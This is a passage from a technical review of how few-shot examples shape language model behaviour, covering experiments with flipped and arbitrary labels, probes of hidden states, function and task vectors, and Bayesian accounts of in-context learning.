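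Much of the average gain comes from a single dataset, in which the model decides whether two questions are duplicates. Accuracy on that dataset rose from 40.6%, worse than guessing, to 78.4%. Without it, the average gain is 5.7 points. The two entailment datasets gained 14 to 17 points, whereas sentiment gained only 1 or 2. "Entailment", "neutral" and "contradiction" are technical terms with fine distinctions between them, which examples can show. But ChatGPT did slightly worse on entailment when Long and colleagues added examples to its list of labels, so this benefit also depends on the model.

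The choice of examples also matters. When Long and colleagues replaced the random examples with the five most similar to the query, discrimination improved by 3 to 4 points in three models and by half a point in Llama 2. Part of this gain probably comes from copying labels, since a text's nearest neighbours tend to share its label. When the similar examples came only from wrong classes, ChatGPT's accuracy fell 17 points below its score with no examples.

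### Do the labels have to be correct?

If examples mostly show which answers are allowed, wrong labels should do little harm, because they still show this. Long and colleagues found support for this when they gave every example an incorrect label. The share of answers that became valid hardly changed (for ChatGPT, it was 18.3% with incorrect labels and 18.7% with correct ones), and ChatGPT's average gain in accuracy fell by only about a point. Mistral's average gain, however, fell from 8.9 points to 3.9.

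The results on TREC were again different. ChatGPT gave as many valid answers as before, but its gain fell from 21.4 points to 12.1, and Llama 2's fell from 29.0 to 13.6. Correct labels matter more when the label names are less informative.

The labels in the examples also matter more in larger models. Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently*, reversed these labels, so that positive reviews were labeled "negative", but scored answers against the true labels. A model that followed the examples perfectly would score 0%, and one that ignored the reversal would score the same as before. They gave 16 examples per class, about twice as many as Min and colleagues used on two-class tasks. Small models' scores changed little. OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% to 22.5%, so it mostly gave the reversed labels.

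When labels were reversed, the accuracy of GPT-3, the largest model that Min and colleagues tested, fell only to the level of guessing. Their finding that labels hardly matter may therefore not extend to more capable models. Instruction tuning counteracted the effect of model size. Google's PaLM fell as low as 31% accuracy with reversed labels, while its instruction-tuned version, Flan-PaLM, never fell clearly below chance.

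Krishna Kumar repeated the test on eight newer models with 1 to 12 billion parameters and concluded that such models cannot learn reversed meanings. The main argument is a "semantic override rate" of exactly zero. But the rate counts answers that match both the true label and the reversed one. No answer can match both, so the rate would be zero for any model.

With eight reversed examples, Llama 3.1's accuracy on SST2 fell from 92.5% to 47.4%, even though the instruction named the task and both labels. Wrong labels can evidently make a modern small model much less accurate. It is less clear whether the model learned the reversed rule, because on a two-class task, following the rule half the time looks the same as guessing. AG News gives clearer evidence because it has four classes. Only 20.8% of the answers matched the altered labels and 43.9% were still correct, so the examples mostly disrupted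 the model's classification rather than teaching it the altered labels.

Other recent work gives more support to the view that models learn from their examples. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) reports that even models with about 1.3 billion parameters pick up reversed labels. But it scores answers against the reversed labels, so a model that goes from mostly true answers to guessing also seems to improve. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) found that a model could learn reversed sentiment labels in financial news, but needed many more examples than it needed to adopt a persona. Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2024), in *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, take the middle position that models use the labels in their examples but never fully lose the associations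 they learned in training.

### Labels and rules that a model cannot guess

Reversed labels contradict what the model already knows. Meaningless labels remove that conflict, so the model can learn how inputs map to labels only from the examples. Wei and colleagues replaced "negative" and "positive" with "foo" and "bar". Large models lost little accuracy, while small ones lost much more. On one entailment dataset, PaLM scored near chance with 8 and 62 billion parameters but well above it with 540 billion. Instruction tuning helped this time, adding 9.6 points for the smallest PaLM.

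Yoo and colleagues had already found that letters or numbers paired consistently with the texts worked better than real label words paired at random. Some models can therefore learn a mapping from examples, even if classifying sentiment or news topics rarely requires it.

Examples can impose a set of labels even when the labels make no sense. Liu (2026, *In-Context Fixation*) gave eight short examples in the style of "barks, fetches sticks: dog" to six base models with up to 8 billion parameters. When all eight were labelled "cat", accuracy on descriptions of dogs was 12% or less, compared with 51% to 86% when the labels were balanced. These figures make the failure look worse than it is, because Liu scored only the dogs. A model that always answers "cat" gets 0% on that test but would get 50% on a balanced one. Eight "cat" labels in a row are also fair evidence that the answer is always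 "cat".

Liu's test with five different nonsense words as labels is more informative. Four of the models gave these words 42% to 67% of the total probability and gave "dog" less than 0.2%. Small base models respond as if the labels in the examples were the only ones allowed, although examples never show this. The prompts contained no instruction, and adding one that named "dog" and "cat" might weaken the effect.

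In Long and colleagues' tests, five examples did about as well as a list of labels because the models had already learned what sentiment and news topics are. *Is In-Context Learning Learning?* (de Wynter, 2025) uses tasks where prior knowledge helps much less, such as deciding whether a string of digits has an even number of zeros or whether a series of moves joins two parts of a path through a maze. De Wynter tested four models, including GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o, on nine such tasks with up to 100 examples. Some prompts described the task, some gave only examples, and some replaced the description with random words.

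A prompt with two examples and no description scored worst on five of the nine tasks. On the maze-joining task it averaged 9%, far below chance for a yes-or-no question. De Wynter counted unreadable answers as wrong, which can explain a score too low to come from poor judgement. With 100 examples and no description, the average was 77%, the best result for any prompt on that task. Prompts that began with random words also started badly and nearly caught up as examples were added. On average, accuracy peaked at 50 to 100 examples. Examples can therefore replace a description of an unfamiliar task, but it may take dozens of them, and a one-sentence description gives the model a much better start.

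de Wynter lists label correctness among the things that matter little once there are many examples. The random-label test doesn't show this, because the test questions had random labels too, and no method could have predicted them. Another result is more surprising. When every example had a negative label, GPT-4o did as well as usual or better on average, the opposite of what Liu found in small base models. Most of de Wynter's prompts described the task, and that may have kept GPT-4o from simply repeating the label. The study left out reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, and de Wynter expects them to do better on these tasks.

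## Evidence from inside the model

Corrupting the examples shows which parts of them a model needs, but not what goes wrong inside the model without them. A model that answers a minimal prompt badly may have computed the right answer but assigned higher probability to other words. Examples would then only need to change the last steps of its computation. If the model never computed the answer because nothing in the prompt identified the task, examples have to act earlier. Most of the evidence suggests that they act earlier, and the main contrary result came from a probe that didn't work properly.

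### Reading an answer from the layers

These models are stacks of layers, and the 8-billion-parameter LLaMA-3.1 has 32. For every token, the model holds a vector of several thousand numbers, called the hidden state, and each layer adds another vector to it. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's hidden state into probabilities for the next token.

A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains to predict a label from these hidden states. To probe for sentiment, the researcher runs labelled reviews through the model, saves the hidden states at one layer, and trains the probe to predict each review's label from its hidden states. If the probe does well on new reviews, the hidden states at that layer contain information that separates positive from negative.

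Pecher and colleagues trained a separate probe for every layer, prompt and dataset. In the first version of their study, the probes were linear, meaning they multiply each number in the hidden state by a fixed weight and add up the results. The probes generally did well in the middle layers with every kind of prompt, and only slightly better when the prompt contained examples. Accuracy peaked around layer 20 and then fell to about chance in the last layers. The researchers concluded that underspecification barely affects the model's internal processing and that the harm occurs in the final layers.

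The late decline was poor evidence for this even then. Pecher and colleagues mention only one exception, LLaMA-2, whose decline came earlier. They don't say that the decline was absent with instruction prompts, and a decline that also happens with clear instructions can't be due to underspecification.

### A better probe and a different conclusion

The revised version replaces the linear probe with a support vector machine with a radial kernel. This classifier compares a new hidden state with selected ones from the training set and gives more weight to those nearby, so the boundary between classes can curve. It is trained on the whole training set, whereas the probe in the first version was trained on only as many items as the test set had. The revised version also adds four datasets and two models.

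With the new probe, label decodability (the probe's accuracy) was about 10% lower for minimal prompts than for instruction prompts on multiple-choice questions, but differed little on SST2 and AG News. Underspecification therefore affects the hidden states, at least on some tasks. In the first version, probes had also done markedly better with instruction prompts on MMLU for LLaMA-3.1, but this looked like an exception because MMLU was the only multiple-choice dataset.

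Pecher and colleagues think the linear probe failed in late layers because the relation between hidden states and labels becomes non-linear there. This can't be the whole explanation, because the model itself uses a linear rule at the end. It gives each label *c* a score

$$\text{score}(c)=w_c\cdot h$$

where *h* is the last hidden state of the final token and *w* with the subscript *c* is a fixed vector for that label. The model rescales *h* first, but that doesn't affect which label wins. Base LLaMA-3.1 classified 85% of SST2 sentences correctly in this way with instruction prompts. A linear rule with that accuracy therefore exists in the last layer, and a linear probe that does no better than guessing there has failed to find it.

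The probe's training is a more likely cause. Hidden states tend to get larger in later layers, which weakens the penalty that keeps this type of probe from fitting noise. With a few thousand weights, the probe can fit a lot of it. The curved probe's success shows that the information was still there, but not that it had become non-linear.

### What a trained probe can miss or invent

A successful probe doesn't show that the model uses the information the probe finds. Someone could probably train a probe to detect whether a review mentions an actor, but that wouldn't mean the model uses this information to classify sentiment. The model has to infer what to look for from the prompt alone, without the labelled data used to train the probe.

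This matters most for SST2 and AG News. Words such as "dull" and "election" strongly indicate the class, so a classifier trained on almost any reasonable representation of the text will do well. The high accuracy in early layers fits this explanation. Since the probes may only be detecting the words of the review, they can't show that a model given "All in all, the film was" has judged the film but is failing to say so.

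Multiple-choice questions provide a stricter test. The right letter depends on the order of the options, so a probe can find it only if the model has compared the options and linked the best one to its letter. These are also the questions where minimal prompts do worse, by about 10%. The drop could come from a few prompts that fail completely, as some did in the accuracy results, but we can't tell from the averages.

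A failed probe is equally hard to interpret. In the first version, probes of LLaMA-2 stayed near chance (25%) on MMLU, yet the base model scored around 40% with instruction prompts, so it was using information that the probes had missed.

### Turning examples into a vector

A stronger test is to change the hidden state and see whether the model's answer changes. Todd, Li and colleagues did this in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023). They condensed the effect of a set of examples into one vector and added it to the hidden state for a prompt with no examples.

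Their method relies on how a layer updates the hidden state. At layer *l*,

$$h_l=h_{l-1}+m_l+\sum_j a_{lj}$$

where *m* is the output of a small network that works on one token at a time, and *a* with the subscript *lj* is the output of attention head *j*. Attention heads are the parts that move information between tokens, so anything the final token receives from the examples must come through them. Todd and colleagues build the vector as follows:

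1. They collect prompts with ten examples of a task, such as countries and their capitals, and keep those that the model completes correctly. For each head, they average its output at the final token.
2. They shuffle the answers in the examples, which makes the model less accurate. They then replace the output of one head with its average from the intact prompts, and measure how much the probability of the right answer rises.
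3. They repeat this for every head, average the effect over many tasks, and keep the heads with the largest effects. For GPT-J, a model with 448 heads, they keep ten.
4. For each task, they add up the average outputs of those heads. The sum is the function vector.
5. They add the function vector to the hidden state of a new prompt's final token, about a third of the way through the layers.

The table shows average accuracy on six tasks, including capitals, antonyms and translation, using only queries that the model answered correctly with ten ordinary examples. A score of 100% would therefore mean that the vector fully replaced the examples.

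| Model | No examples | No examples, with vector | Shuffled examples | Shuffled examples, with vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J (6B) | 5.5% | 57.5% | 39.1% | 90.8% |
| GPT-NeoX (20B) | 6.7% | 57.1% | 32.5% | 90.7% |
| Llama 2 (70B) | 8.2% | 83.8% | 52.3% | 96.5% |

A prompt that contains only "Egypt" could be a request for a capital, a currency or a language, so the models may know the facts and still score low without examples. Adding one vector is enough for Llama 2 to get most of the answers right, which shows that it mainly lacked information about which task to do. Such vectors also work in ordinary sentences. GPT-J normally continues 'The word "daily" means' with "every day", but when the vector for English-to-French translation is added, it continues with "tous les jours".

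Adding the vector has a strong effect in the early and middle layers and a much weaker one in late layers. Apparently, it has to be added early enough for later layers to carry out the task. If examples only made the right kind of word more likely in the output, adding the vector near the end should work too.

The vectors also contain more than a set of permitted answers. When Todd and colleagues converted the vector for capitals directly into word probabilities, the top words were "Moscow", "Bangkok" and "Paris", so part of it encodes the kind of answer. They then built new vectors that gave the same probabilities for the top 100 words. Without examples, accuracy fell from 83.2% with the original vector to 58.1% with the new one for capitals, and from 48.2% to 4.8% for antonyms. The results with shuffled examples also support this, because those examples already show the format and the kind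 of answer, yet the vector still raises accuracy by 44 to 58 points.

### Do instructions produce the same vector?

If examples merely replace an instruction, one might expect both to work through the same parts of the model. Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025), in *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, tested this on 50 tasks, mostly with Llama models of 3 and 8 billion parameters. Given examples of each task, a much larger Llama model wrote instructions such as "Map country names to their capitals". The researchers kept the five that worked best and applied the same method as Todd and colleagues, except that they replaced the shuffled examples with irrelevant text (random tokens, Wikipedia extracts or instructions for other tasks).

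Vectors made from instructions also raised accuracy when the prompt contained no examples or instructions, from below 20% to above 50% in the best models. But they came mostly from different heads than the vectors made from examples. The lists of the 20 most influential heads for each kind of prompt shared seven heads in the 3-billion-parameter models and four in the 8-billion-parameter ones.

That is still at least ten times the overlap expected by chance. Two random sets of 20 heads would share 0.4 heads on average in the larger model, which has 1,024 heads, and 0.6 in the smaller one. The mechanisms are therefore related but not identical.

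Some of the difference may come from the method. Shuffled examples still show the format and the kind of answer, so the search for example heads favours heads that restore the exact relation between input and answer. Irrelevant text shows neither, so the search for instruction heads also favours heads that supply either one. The two lists could then differ somewhat even if the model handled examples and instructions in the same way.

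Davidson and colleagues also added both vectors at once. This worked better than either vector alone in every main model except the base version of Llama-3.1, for which they suspect they chose a poor layer. They take this as a sign that the vectors carry complementary information. In their control, however, adding the same vector twice did about as well for some models and tests, which weakens the argument because part of the benefit comes from a stronger push in the same direction.

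They also mixed the two methods, using the heads identified with instructions but taking their outputs for examples, and then doing the reverse. Accuracy fell in both cases, but usually less in the first. The heads that matter for instructions therefore seem to play a minor part in processing examples as well, while the main example heads are less useful for instructions.

Instruction tuning seems to build much of the ability to use instructions. Vectors from instructions generally worked better in instruction-tuned models, and adding those vectors to the corresponding base models substantially improved three of them. Vectors from examples worked in both kinds of model. This difference may help explain why Pecher and colleagues found that instruction prompts sometimes did worse than minimal ones, mostly in base models.

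These results count against the idea that examples are just an instruction in another form. But different heads can lead to the same answer, so the results don't show that examples will improve accuracy when the instruction is already clear. In the tests by Long and colleagues, adding five examples to a list of labels helped little in three of four models. Davidson and colleagues also left out a few classification tasks because short instructions, unlike examples, didn't convey the answer format. Their study therefore can't show how examples and instructions compare on the tasks where an underspecified prompt causes the most trouble.

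Results from models that process images as well as text suggest that instructions and examples may lead to similar internal representations of a task. *Vision-Language Models Create Cross-Modal Task Representations* (Luo, Darrell and Bar, 2025) examined the whole hidden state near the end of the prompt instead of the output of selected heads. These states grouped by task, whether an instruction, text examples or image examples had specified it. The two findings are compatible, since different heads can add similar information to the same hidden state. Davidson and colleagues also found that the outputs of the shared heads became more alike in later layers.

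Luo and colleagues also show that a model can form a usable representation of a task from examples and still fail to apply it to a query. They gave the model Idefics2 written examples of a task, such as countries and their capitals, followed by a picture as the query. It answered 18% of queries correctly on average over six tasks. When they instead took the hidden state produced by the written examples and inserted it while the model processed the picture alone, accuracy rose to 51%.

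### Recognising the labels and choosing between them

Function vectors combine the contributions of all the selected heads. *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* (Yang, Cho and Inoue, 2025) instead separates task recognition heads, which make the model answer with one of the labels, from task learning heads, which help it pick the right one.

To find them, they compare the output *a* of each head with the vectors *w* that the model uses to score the labels. The recognition score is the length of *P*(*a*), the part of the output that can be built by combining the label vectors. The learning score measures how far that part points towards the correct label *y\** and away from the others:

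$$\text{recognition}=\|P(a)\|,\qquad \text{learning}=\frac{\operatorname{mean}_{y\neq y^*}\;a\cdot(w_{y^*}-w_y)}{\|P(a)\|}$$

Recognition heads should therefore mainly affect the total probability of the labels, while learning heads should mainly affect how that probability is divided among them. Yang and colleagues tested this by disabling the top 3% of each type of head in Llama 3, using seven classification datasets and eight examples per prompt. Disabling the top recognition heads reduced the share of answers that were permitted labels from nearly 100% to about 20%. Disabling the top learning heads reduced that share by only about 10%, but reduced accuracy by about 30%.

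Recognition heads give more weight to the labels in the examples, and many of them are induction heads, which find earlier occurrences of the current token and copy what came next. After "Sentiment:", an induction head finds the earlier uses of "Sentiment:" and copies the labels that followed. A head like this would help a model keep to the permitted labels even if the examples were labelled wrongly, as in the scrambling experiments. It might also contribute to the bias towards labels that appear often in the examples.

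Learning heads give more weight to the query. This raises some doubt about their name, because a head that attends mostly to the review may be applying what the model had already learned about sentiment. Disabling these heads still reduced accuracy when arbitrary tokens such as "0" and "1" replaced the labels, which is better evidence of learning because the model had to get the pairing from the examples.

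In the same test, disabling the recognition heads had little effect. Yang and colleagues expected this because they had identified those heads using the original labels. But they report that recognition heads overlap across datasets more than learning heads do, and conclude that recognition heads are a general mechanism for recognising labels. A general mechanism should also matter when the labels are "0" and "1". Perhaps only some of these heads are general and the rest are tied to particular label words.

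The researchers trace poor zero-shot results mainly to weak task recognition. When they added a vector built from recognition heads to prompts without examples, accuracy rose to about the level reached with examples, whereas a vector from learning heads helped less. This result partly reflects the scoring, which let the model choose any token in its vocabulary and counted anything outside the label set as wrong. Comparing only the labels with each other would have hidden many of those failures. The zero-shot prompts also didn't list the labels, so the improvement is again over an underspecified prompt.

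But when the models had to write a short film review with a given sentiment, the vector from learning heads improved the ratings most. Such a task has no fixed list of labels, so recognising labels can't help much. Examples therefore contribute different things depending on the kind of answer the task requires, and results from classification may not carry over to free writing.

### What a single vector leaves out

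A function vector can replace examples for some tasks but not for others. Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, studied a close relative, the task vector, which is the hidden state at the final token of a prompt with examples. They propose that a task vector acts like a single example, formed as a weighted mixture of the real ones. In a simplified model with one layer, the rule that the model can recover from such a mixture is

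$$W=Y\beta\,(X\beta)^{\top}$$

where the columns of *X* and *Y* are the example inputs and answers, and β contains the weights. This matrix turns every input into a multiple of the same vector, *Y*β. Suppose it has to turn *x* into *y* and also *y* back into *x*. Both must then be multiples of *Y*β, so *y* = *cx* for some number *c*. Applying *W* again gives *x* = *c*²*x*, so *c* must be 1 or −1. The rule can therefore copy its input or reverse its sign, but it can't swap two unrelated things.

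Dong and colleagues tested this prediction on a 7-billion-parameter Llama model by combining tasks with their opposites. The task vector gave 91% accuracy when every query was a lower-case letter to capitalise, and 99% in the other direction. When the queries mixed both cases and the model had to switch each one, accuracy was still 100% with ten ordinary examples but 55% with the vector. With the vector, the model could produce the right letter, but it chose between upper and lower case almost at random. The vector also gave lower accuracy than examples on mixed translation and grammar tasks, though some of these were hard for the model even with examples. When it converted verbs between present and past tense, for instance, accuracy with examples was 98% and 99% in the separate directions but 52% when they were mixed.

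The formula predicts the failure on mixed letters, but taken literally it also predicts that a vector can't capitalise the alphabet, since *a* and *b* would produce multiples of the same output. In real models, much of the rule evidently comes from training. A simpler reading is that a vector can select one familiar operation, such as "make it upper case", but can't easily encode a rule that depends on the input. This would also explain the two exceptions Dong and colleagues found, copying and antonyms, because each uses the same operation in both directions.

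Combining function vectors gives similarly uneven results. Todd and colleagues added and subtracted three vectors to make one for "give the capital of the last country in this list". The combined vector scored 60% with GPT-J, against 32% for ten examples. A vector made the same way for translating the last word in a list scored 6%, against 45% for examples.

On a 13-billion-parameter Llama model, a task vector without examples averaged 50.7% on the two-way tasks, while four examples without a vector scored 67.2%. Adding a vector to the final query in the four-example prompt raised the score to 70.4%, and adding one to each example as well raised it to 72.5%. On one-way grammar tasks, however, the vector alone scored 85.2%, close to the 88.9% with four examples. A private rule, such as an office's definition of an urgent message, is likely to have conditions and exceptions, so experiments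 with single vectors may underestimate how much examples help convey it.

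## The theory that examples identify the task

The function vectors of Todd and colleagues fit an older idea, that a model has already learned many tasks and the prompt only needs to show which one is meant. *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) built a theory on this idea. (This is a different group from the Xie and colleagues who wrote *Beyond Prompt Engineering*.) In this theory, the prompt is evidence about a hidden task, and the model infers the task using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities.

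"An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference" traces the ability to ordinary training text, where a document usually keeps to one theme. Short biographies, for example, tend to give a name, a nationality and then an occupation. To predict such text well, a model has to infer from the opening words what kind of document it is. It can do the same with the lines "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", and so complete "Marie Curie was" with "Polish". Real biographies don't jump between people like this, but the pattern of name and nationality still explains the lines better than the alternatives. A post from the Stanford AI Lab describes this as "locating" a task that the model has already learned.

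Formally, the model's answer is an average over the tasks it knows, weighted by how probable the prompt makes each task *T*:

$$P(\text{answer}\mid\text{prompt})=\sum_{T}P(\text{answer}\mid T,\text{prompt})\,P(T\mid\text{prompt})$$

After a minimal prompt, a model still gives some probability to many tasks, so it can continue a film review with "fun" or "shot in Prague" as easily as with a label. Examples shift the probability towards the tasks they fit.

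### Wording and examples as evidence

Bayes' rule also lets us count the wording and the examples as separate evidence. Take the intended task *T* and a single rival *R*. In words, the log odds of the intended task equal the log odds set by the wording plus one log likelihood ratio per example:

$$\log\frac{P(T\mid w,e_1,\dots,e_k)}{P(R\mid w,e_1,\dots,e_k)}=\log\frac{P(T\mid w)}{P(R\mid w)}+\sum_{i=1}^{k}\log\frac{P(e_i\mid T)}{P(e_i\mid R)}$$

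Here *w* is the wording and *e*₁ to *e*ₖ are the examples. The odds are the probability of *T* divided by that of *R*. An example's likelihood ratio is its probability under *T* divided by its probability under *R*. Adding the logarithms of numbers is equivalent to multiplying the numbers, so each example multiplies the odds by its likelihood ratio.

Suppose one wording gives the intended task a probability of 0.5 and another gives it 0.05, so the starting odds are 1 to 1 and 1 to 19. If each example multiplies the odds by 20, one example raises the probabilities to 0.95 and 0.51, and a second raises them to 0.998 and 0.955. The table also shows the results for weaker examples, which multiply the odds by only 3.

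| Number of examples | Better wording, 20-to-1 examples | Worse wording, 20-to-1 examples | Better wording, 3-to-1 examples | Worse wording, 3-to-1 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.51 | 0.75 | 0.14 |
| 2 | 0.998 | 0.955 | 0.90 | 0.32 |
| 3 | over 0.999 | 0.998 | 0.96 | 0.59 |
| 4 | over 0.999 | over 0.999 | 0.99 | 0.81 |

One 20-to-1 example barely narrows the gap due to wording, from 0.45 to 0.44, but a second nearly closes it. With 3-to-1 examples, the gap first widens to 0.61 and is still 0.18 after four. A few weak examples can therefore make a model more sensitive to wording. This may have happened to base LLaMA-3.1 on film reviews in the test by Pecher and colleagues, though label bias could also explain the result.

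The gap closes because both probabilities approach 1, but the odds still differ 19-fold however many examples follow. The better wording therefore raises the odds about as much as one 20-to-1 example or nearly three 3-to-1 examples.

In most measurements of sensitivity, the first example had the largest effect. A single example could close the gap in this case only if it favoured the task by about 1,000 to 1, which would give probabilities of 0.999 and 0.98. A complete worked question might well do that, because its subject, layout and answer format all count as evidence. But the formula assumes that the wording doesn't affect how much evidence an example provides. Minimal prompts usually repeat their wording in every example, so poor wording may weaken the examples too.

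### Four predictions

Given enough examples, every wording ends up near certainty, so the vaguest prompts gain the most. This fits the large gains that Long and colleagues found with a bare prompt. A single 20-to-1 example, however, helps most when the starting probability is about 0.18, which it raises to 0.82. A prompt that starts at 0.001 reaches only 0.02 after one such example and needs three to reach 0.89.

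A clear instruction should leave little for examples to add. If it already gives the intended task a probability of 0.95, examples can raise that by at most 0.05. In three of the four models Long and colleagues tested, adding examples to a list of labels did help little. But an instruction sets the starting odds only if the model acts on it. Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025), in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, told models how often a coin lands on heads and then measured the probability they gave to "heads". Base models mostly gave it 60% to 80%, whatever the prompt stated. Instruction-tuned models did somewhat better. Showing a sequence of flips worked much better than stating the bias, and as few as three flips improved results markedly. Examples can therefore help a base model a lot even when the instruction is precise.

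Examples that fit two tasks equally well have a likelihood ratio of 1 between those tasks, so they can't show which one is intended. They may still rule out everything else. Suppose the intended task and a close rival each start with a probability of 0.05, other tasks share the remaining 0.90, and each example favours the first two over the others 20 to 1. After two examples, the intended task has a probability of 0.49, but more examples of this kind can't raise it above 0.5. Schick and Schütze's pizza and sushi reviews have the same ambiguity, because sorting by food and sorting by price both fit the examples.

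Finally, if the theory is right, examples of the wrong task should mislead the model. If an instruction gives the intended task a probability of 0.95, one example that favours the rival task 20 to 1 lowers it to 0.49, and a second lowers it to 0.05. In Krishna Kumar's test, eight reversed labels roughly halved Llama 3.1's accuracy, a much slower change than in the calculation. Under the formula, either a reversed rule starts with a very low probability or each reversed label is weak evidence for it.

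### What the proofs assume

Xie and colleagues proved that the model's most likely answer becomes the best possible one as the number of examples grows without limit. They assume that each training document comes from one hidden task, and that each task is a hidden Markov model, a simple generator that moves at random between hidden states and emits a word at each. They also assume that the language model has learned the resulting distribution exactly, that the prompt's task is among the training tasks, and that this task gives every possible prompt some probability. The separator between examples, such as a line break, must not strongly suggest one task over another.

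The examples must also outweigh the confusion caused by joining unrelated texts. For an example of *L* tokens and every rival task *R*, the condition is

$$\sum_{j=1}^{L}\mathrm{KL}_j(T\,\|\,R)>\epsilon_{\text{start}}+\epsilon_{\text{delim}}$$

Each term on the left is the average evidence that one token provides for *T* over *R*. The terms on the right bound the misleading evidence from the unnatural start of each example and from the separator. Longer examples add to the left side but not to the right, so they better distinguish *T* from *R*. Both the text of an example and its label contribute evidence.

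Xie and colleagues tested this theory by training small models on artificial documents generated from five tasks. Accuracy rose with the number and length of the examples, but not when the training documents came from only one task. The models also failed on tasks outside the original five. In some settings, a few examples were worse than none, and accuracy recovered only when more were added. Xie and colleagues suggest that the prompt's unfamiliar layout interferes with the model's predictions at first, which could also explain why a single example lowered GPT-3's accuracy on LAMBADA.

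The choice of network evidently matters too, which a theory based only on the training text doesn't account for. In one setting, an LSTM, an older kind of network, reached 95.8% accuracy, while the largest transformer, the design behind today's language models, reached 84.7%. Yet the LSTM was no better at predicting held-out documents.

Wies, Levine and Shashua (2023), in *The Learnability of In-Context Learning*, replaced the unlimited supply of examples with a finite one and allowed the model to be slightly wrong about its training text. Their tasks can be any distributions over text that meet these conditions:

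- Given the task, two texts separated by a line break are nearly independent.
- Every token has a probability above some minimum, *c*₂, in every context and under every task.
- Every task makes up at least a minimum share of the training text.
- The tasks differ enough from one another, and the best label leads the others by a sufficient margin.

They proved that the probability of the prompt under a wrong task, divided by its probability under the right one, then shrinks exponentially with the number of examples. This ratio shrinks faster the more the tasks differ, and it still shrinks when the labels are flipped at random. They concluded that in-context learning is "more about identifying the task than about learning it".

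The assumptions largely guarantee this conclusion, because every task is in the training text and the model only has to identify the right one. The condition that tasks differ enough is also stricter than it looks. In the main theorem, the average log likelihood ratio of an example must exceed log(1/*c*₁*c*₂), where *c*₁ is at most 1 and measures how nearly independent the texts are. A lemma used in the proof requires eight times that threshold.

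The condition fails when two tasks share the same inputs and differ only in the label, which is a single token in this set-up. The label's probability is at most 1 under one task and above *c*₂ under the other, so the likelihood ratio stays below 1/*c*₂. The theorem therefore covers tasks that can be identified from the input texts alone, which is also why flipped labels do no harm. It doesn't cover the choice between sorting restaurant reviews by food and sorting them by price.

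### Recognising a task and learning a mapping

*What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context* (Pan, Gao and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes two ways examples can help. In task recognition, the model uses the example texts and the set of labels, but not which label goes with which text, and applies what it learned in training. In task learning, it uses the pairs to learn a new mapping from texts to labels.

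They measured recognition by giving the examples random labels, as Min and colleagues did. To measure learning, they removed all task information from the prompt and replaced the labels with digits, letters or symbols. They randomly reassigned these replacements to the labels for every test item, because even "0" is slightly associated with "negative". The tests covered 16 classification datasets and models from the GPT-3, LLaMA and OPT families, with 350 million to 175 billion parameters.

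Recognition hardly improved with larger models or more examples. With eight randomly labelled examples, the smallest GPT-3 already scored about 10 points above guessing. Learning improved with both, though small models learned little from additional examples. The largest models did better with 32 examples and arbitrary labels than with random labels in plain English. With 16 examples and arbitrary labels, the largest GPT-3 and OPT models scored as well as they did with correct, natural labels.

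Recognition alone can't produce this result. Suppose a coin toss decides whether "0" or "1" stands for positive reviews. The texts and the set of labels are the same either way, so a model that ignores which label goes with which text will be right half the time, and it has to use the pairs to score any higher.

The Bayesian account can accommodate this by treating each assignment of labels as a separate hidden task, so that each labeled example is evidence for some assignments over others. Pan and colleagues concede that what they call learning may be an advanced form of recognition. But DBPedia's 14 topics allow about 87 billion assignments of 14 symbols, and training can't have covered them all. More plausibly, the model combines topics learned in training with a pairing inferred from the prompt. That would explain why learning improved faster for sentiment than for entailment, where the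 classes are harder to tell apart. It also suggests that a private rule with unfamiliar classes will be harder to learn than new names for familiar classes. Wies and colleagues leave tasks absent from the training text as an open question.

The two abilities also seem to develop separately. Yang and colleagues linked them to different attention heads, and Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024) found in *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning* that the abilities compete during training. Models did worse at in-context learning as the competition grew stronger.

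### Do real models update this way?

The likelihood ratios in the formula have the same product in any order. *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* (2025) points out that order can matter only if it carries information, for instance because someone chose each example in light of earlier ones. Otherwise the examples are exchangeable. Zhao and colleagues' test with two film reviews showed that real models do respond to order, so they can't be following the formula exactly.

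Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested another consequence of exact updating, the martingale property. A model that has seen 50 coin flips can invent more flips and read them as if they were real. Since invented flips contain no new information, its prediction should stay the same on average. With 25 invented flips, most models passed, though GPT-4 often didn't. Failures were more frequent with 100. Most models also failed on numbers drawn from a bell curve, and both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 failed on invented patient records. Falck and colleagues conclude that in-context learning is not Bayesian. Their tests rule out exact updating, but the data were all artificial, and a model's predictions may drift when it extends its own text even if it updates sensibly on a few real examples.

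Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, accept that order effects refute exact updating and ask how much they cost. If *b* is the correct Bayesian prediction, *q* with the superscript *g* is the model's prediction under order *g*, and *q̄* is its average over orders, then

$$\operatorname{mean}_g\,\mathrm{KL}(b\,\|\,q^{g})=\mathrm{KL}(b\,\|\,\bar q)+J,\qquad J\ge 0$$

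The left side is the average penalty for using a single order. It equals the penalty that remains after averaging over orders, plus an extra penalty *J* that comes from order alone. For a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, the total penalty after 256 binary outcomes was 0.02 bits per prediction, where a fair coin flip carries 1 bit. That is very small, but most few-shot prompts contain far fewer than 256 outcomes.

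The models in Gupta and colleagues' study also came close to Bayesian updating, except that they gave older flips less weight. The coin in these tests switched from 75% heads to 25% halfway through, and a Bayesian who suspected such a change would also favour recent flips. Favouring recent examples is an error when the examples are an unordered set, as in most classification prompts.

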